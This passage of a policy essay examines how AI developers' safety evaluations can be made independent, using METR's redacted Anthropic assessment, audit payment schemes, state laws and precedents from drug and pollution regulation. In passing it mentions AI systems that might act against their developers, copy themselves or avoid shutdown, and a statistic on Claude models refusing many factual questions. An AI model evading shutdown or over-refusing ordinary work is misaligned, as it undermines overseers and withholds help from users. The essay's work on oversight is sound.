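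Outside sceptics have a mixed record. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which now looks too low. Redwood made a better point in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, when it asked what Anthropic meant by a 4-fold gain and whether the figure was the company's own view or only its staff's. Redwood also thought a true 4-fold gain in labour very unlikely at the time, but nobody can score that judgement because Anthropic never defined the claim well enough.

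### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Anthropic could decline particular requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

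Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR reported this reason without endorsing it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

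The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions much more than others. The benchmark analysis is public, including its wide range of results. But Cotra notes that METR redacted its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted too. Public readers therefore know fairly well how fast the index rose, but they mostly have to trust METR's explanation of why it rose.

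There are other possible causes. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. Epoch AI's earlier study *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can raise benchmark scores quickly without AI having done any of the research. Reasoning models probably don't explain this case, since they first appeared during METR's baseline period, but a later change in method could have had a similar effect.

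Anthropic does not always redact METR's reviews. In October, METR had published a lighter review of another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against their users or developers. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of the review's conclusions. The different treatment fits Anthropic's explanation, because details of how it speeds up research would be more useful to a rival. It would also fit a company that wanted to hide how close it was to its threshold, though it would then be odd that Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion.

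Even the British parliamentary committee has so far been unable to check the assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the unredacted version on 27 November. White refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic could show the committee sensitive material without making it public, and that the company's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic's stated grounds hardly justify refusing a confidential copy, unless the company expects the committee to leak it.

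### Critics of Anthropic and of METR

Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The policy's wording supports her view, because it covers progress that Anthropic *expects* as well as progress it has observed, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is close to saying that it expects to. But "may" is weaker than "expect", METR's index estimate is slightly under 2, and the index covers only work that someone can grade. Solving more well-specified tasks doesn't show that a model has become better at deciding which experiment to run next.

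Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full assessment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* complains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal check set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it.

METR's critics doubt that it could have done much if Anthropic had been uncooperative. Gyges calls METR understaffed for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke its authority. The assessment partly supports both complaints, since it took about six person-months and Anthropic ultimately decided what readers could see. But METR still published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public one, so the evidence better supports the critics' doubts about its power than doubts about its willingness to disagree.

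### What a regulator could conclude

A regulator could be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since October 2025, because even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1, and Anthropic, which has the most data, agrees. The regulator could also use "about 2, quite possibly 1.3 or 3" as its estimate of the speed-up on well-specified tasks. It has no good reason to raise or lower that figure because of METR's ties, since nobody has shown that they affected the estimate and it is unclear in which direction they would bias it. But because they might have biased it either way, the regulator should allow for a little more uncertainty than METR does.

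This leaves open whether the true figure is above or below 2, but a decision may not depend on knowing. Under the earlier rule for acting at a threshold, a 40% chance of being over is enough if missing a real crossing is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. METR describes this as an early warning threshold, and a false alarm might mean that Anthropic adds some safeguards and outside checks a few months before it needs them. Most regulators would probably accept that, and could treat the threshold as met without deciding whether 1.9 is close enough to 2.

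The public evidence supports much less about causes. METR's 80% is a guess by informed people, and the regulator can't check it. It would be unwise to base forecasts on that guess, including Cotra's warning that the speed-up could compound and lead to superintelligence within a year. Dismissing the forecast for lack of evidence would be equally unwise, because the company chose to remove that evidence.

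Reading the redacted material would help the regulator most in judging AI's share of the speed-up and possible bottlenecks. It would help less in checking the 1.9 figure, which depends on a short series of models and on benchmarks that Anthropic says are barely adequate for measuring them. For that, the regulator would need harder tests, ideally run by an outside evaluator on the unreleased models.

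## What regulators can require so that less correction is needed

Regulators can reduce both parts of the source correction *u* × *d*. Rules about who chooses and pays evaluators should reduce *d*, a source's usual lean. Rules about access and record-keeping should reduce *u*, the share of that lean which could remain hidden. The best evidence that such rules work comes from pollution inspections in India.

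### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent readings to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They left about half of the factories under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then revisited a random sample of these factories and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

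Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with a limit. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for them.

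Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only where the new rules applied. Screening auditors for honesty would therefore have missed the problem. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment its general policy.

The changes took effect together, so we can't tell whether random assignment, the central fee or the repeat readings mattered most. Measuring a chimney again is also cheap and gives a result close to the true value, while a second AI evaluation can repeat the flaws of the first. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to AI, but not its size.

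A simple calculation shows why random assignment and spot checks work well together. Suppose an evaluator gains *G* from a lenient report, mostly through repeat business, and loses *L* if caught. If the regulator rechecks a share *q* of reports, and a recheck exposes leniency with probability *r*, honesty pays when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *G*.

If *G* is $500,000, *q* is 20% and *r* is 75%, the penalty has to exceed $3.3 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. An evaluator can no longer win repeat business by being lenient if somebody other than the developer assigns the work. If the remaining gain from leniency, such as the hope of a job, is worth $50,000, a penalty of about $333,000 is enough.

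### Who pays and who chooses

A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator, and the worst results tend to come when it does both. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses | What the payer wants | Main weakness |
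|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | A clean report | Evaluators compete to be lenient |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | A fund administrator | Low fees and quick reviews | It needs a law, and developers may lobby the administrator |
| An insurer | The insurer | Accurate estimates of insured losses | Nobody insures some harms, and others are too big to pay for |
| A government | The government | Results that suit its policies | Budget cuts and political pressure |
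| Philanthropists | The donor and the evaluator | Evidence about the risks they care about | A few donors with similar views |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, recommends standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. On payment, its summary calls only for urgently exploring alternatives to having developers pay. Its contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, who know the work well but whose organizations could gain from a larger market for audits.

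The paper also grades audits by how much they rely on the developer's word. Its four levels range from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says the top two are not yet feasible. A regulator could use these levels to help choose *u*.

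Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed payment scheme. A law would make developers pay into a common fund in advance, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A developer could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would get paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

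One proposed model for the levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Companies must fund the Board, but each still hires and pays its own auditor. The Board is therefore a good precedent for collecting a levy but not for assigning evaluators, where Gujarat is a better one. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority falls in between, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

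The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them neutrally. The paper recommends this over direct testing by federal agencies, arguing in part that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise. However, developers could opt out of the fee that funds the system, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to. Tying government contracts to audits, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, would make opting out more expensive.

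Voluntary funds can also leave recipients dependent on their donors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the Board still depends on Meta for more money. Competitors who pool money may worry about antitrust law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that independent management would help, and gives the example of the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first.

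Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. American car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. But a car insurer has millions of past accidents to learn from, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

Governments can help without paying for every evaluation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American agency, favours federal support such as computing power, datasets and help with access. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, the agency also calls for the government to be able to run evaluations itself, as a check on private auditors. A levy doesn't have to replace philanthropy, because evaluators with different funders are less likely to share a bias.

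### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether the models act as intended and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

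Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic as both a supplier and a client.

If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. Accenture could easily survive losing that, but the team doing the evaluations might not. A regulator should look at how much the team depends on the client, since the team writes the report.

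Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that the arrangement isn't ideal, though it had little to lose by doing so. Instead of waiting for a law, it could have put the money into an independently managed trust and let the trustees choose the evaluator.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic handles payment better, since METR takes donations instead of fees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Even so, redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research.

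Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. OpenAI likewise chose the four embedded assessors it named in November, and it decides which internal records they can read. Both companies have signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation.

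### What the law requires

Few governments yet require outside evaluation, and those that do mostly leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

| Place | Rule | Is outside evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 requires large developers to have an annual audit from 2028 | Yes |
| California | SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No |
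| California | SB 813 lets evaluators apply for official recognition, and AB 1405 makes AI auditors register by 2029 | No |
| New York | The RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, centres on safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 sets up a trial with up to five approved evaluators | No |
| European Union | The code of practice asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Only for developers that sign it |

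Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of developers, but Kalkar and colleagues list no body that decides who qualifies. A strict reading could exclude any auditor that does other work for the developer, while a loose one might allow any large firm that could afford to lose the fee. The state has until 2028 to settle this, and neutral assignment of auditors would be easier to introduce before they form long relationships with developers.

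Connecticut's trial could create a new incentive for leniency. A company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil lawsuit, which makes a pass more valuable and so raises *G*. The state would need more spot checks or heavier penalties to compensate.

The European code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could qualify for it more easily by offering evaluators little time or poor access. A regulator can guard against that by asking to see the offer that evaluators turned down. The European Commission also has the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

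The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to have evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months.

### How other regulators settle conflicting studies

Good rules won't stop studies from conflicting. Drug companies must give the American drug regulator, the FDA, data on individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun the analysis. The diabetes drug Avandia shows how this can help. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). RECORD, a large trial funded by the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, found no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart disease.

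An FDA reviewer found cases in RECORD's patient records that the trial seemed to have counted in the drug's favour. In 2010 the FDA restricted the drug and ordered GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent review. Researchers at Duke University judged the cases again without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They put the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease at 0.95 times the rate with other drugs, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

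The company had an obvious interest, and a sceptical reader had found specific faults, but the result hardly changed on review. The review could not fix the trial's design, which let patients and doctors know from the start who was taking the drug. An AI regulator could similarly demand the transcripts of every run and have someone else grade them without seeing the developer's verdicts. That would expose biased grading, but detecting weak elicitation would require running the model again.

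Who funds a reanalysis matters less if both sides accept the people doing it. In the 1990s, American industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and demanded the data. The Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund jointly, arranged for a new team to reanalyse the confidential records. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings.

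The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate went less well. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The usual explanation, which accounts for part of the gap, is that IARC asks whether a substance could cause cancer at any dose, while regulators ask whether people's actual exposure is dangerous. But the European Chemicals Agency also assessed the hazard of the substance itself, and it still disagreed with IARC in 2017.

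IARC and the European food safety authority also looked at different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies and included those on commercial weedkillers, which contain ingredients besides glyphosate. The food safety authority concentrated on glyphosate alone and included unpublished studies from manufacturers. Even when assessing the same animal experiments, IARC gave more weight to whether tumours became more common as the dose rose, while the European reviewers relied more on comparing animals at each dose with undosed animals.

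Each side accused the other of bias. Manufacturers had paid for much of the European evidence, and Christopher Portier, a specialist who had advised IARC's panel, later consulted for law firms suing the manufacturer Monsanto. Listing these ties did little to settle the science, because the two bodies used different evidence and methods and would probably have disagreed anyway. The European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023.

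The dispute led to better rules. Since 2021, companies seeking approval for such products in the European Union have had to notify the food safety authority of the studies they commission, and the authority publishes the studies apart from confidential details. If results conflict seriously, the European Commission can have the authority order a new study with public money. AI regulators could copy that last power almost unchanged, which would let them order a rerun without first proving wrongdoing.

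### Recording the plan before the test

Suppose an evaluator could defend any of five setups, whose scores vary independently around 52% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 47.3%. An evaluator who tries all five and reports only the lowest score will usually put the model below a 50% threshold without stating anything false.

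Pre-registration prevents this by making the evaluator record the method before the test. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the plan would specify the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator could change the plan but would have to explain why, and would report planned tests separately from later exploration. Evaluators could therefore still follow up surprising results, which often lead to the most useful findings.

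They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result. Otherwise an evaluator who lacks the necessary records may feel obliged to pass or fail the model anyway, and a developer could get a pass by withholding the records.

Publishing an evaluation plan too early would let a developer train its model for the test. The evaluator could instead give the regulator a sealed copy and publish the plan with the results. The regulator should also keep a list of evaluations that started but never produced a report, because in drug research, unreported trials did more damage than badly described ones.

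### Opponents and rivals as testers

People who disagree can design a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Each side says in advance which result would change its mind, so neither can easily dismiss the test afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. After many hours of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But they identified near-term questions whose answers would change their minds, including whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

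A regulator should expect more from joint tests of narrower claims. For example, a developer and its critic could agree on a computing budget and a grading rule, then each set up the model for the same hacking tasks. They might still disagree about whether to release the model, but they would have less reason to argue about what it could do.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

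Each company published some findings that favoured its rival, but each also knew that the other was about to publish, which gave both a reason to be polite. A regulator could reduce that pressure by arranging the tests in a circle, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A, so that no two companies could trade favours directly. It would also need to guarantee testers' access to the models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that same August for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would continue to allow safety testing.

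### Costs and new sources of bias

All of these schemes need more qualified evaluators than there are now. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and closely connected to developers' staff, and METR alone has piloted risk assessments with five developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could shrink the pool drastically. Suppose there are ten qualified teams, and each has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to any one developer. If a rule covers only ties to the developer under test, about seven teams remain. If it also covers ties to four rivals, and the ties are independent, only about 17% (0.7⁵) remain, which is fewer than two teams and too few for random assignment to make much difference.

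A regulator can make exceptions at first, if it publishes them, and spend part of any levy on training. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping test cases with known answers into evaluators' normal work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would help a new team prove itself without years of experience or contacts at a developer.

Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so a slow review may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends combining occasional deep reviews of a company's practices with quicker checks after a major release or incident. It also recommends that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

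Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of the best evidence could help a competitor or an attacker. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and a shorter statement to the public. An arbitrator would issue binding decisions in disputes over access. This would let a regulator use a lower *u* than the public, but the public would have to trust the regulator's reading of evidence it couldn't see.

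A government that chooses evaluators can favour those who go easy on its national champions or hard on a company that has annoyed a minister. An independent board gives some protection, but its staff can also be compromised. Former employees of the American accounting board took confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the firms it inspected, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that relies on surprise spot checks would have to protect its own list from similar leaks, and should let evaluators outside its system keep testing models and publishing their findings.
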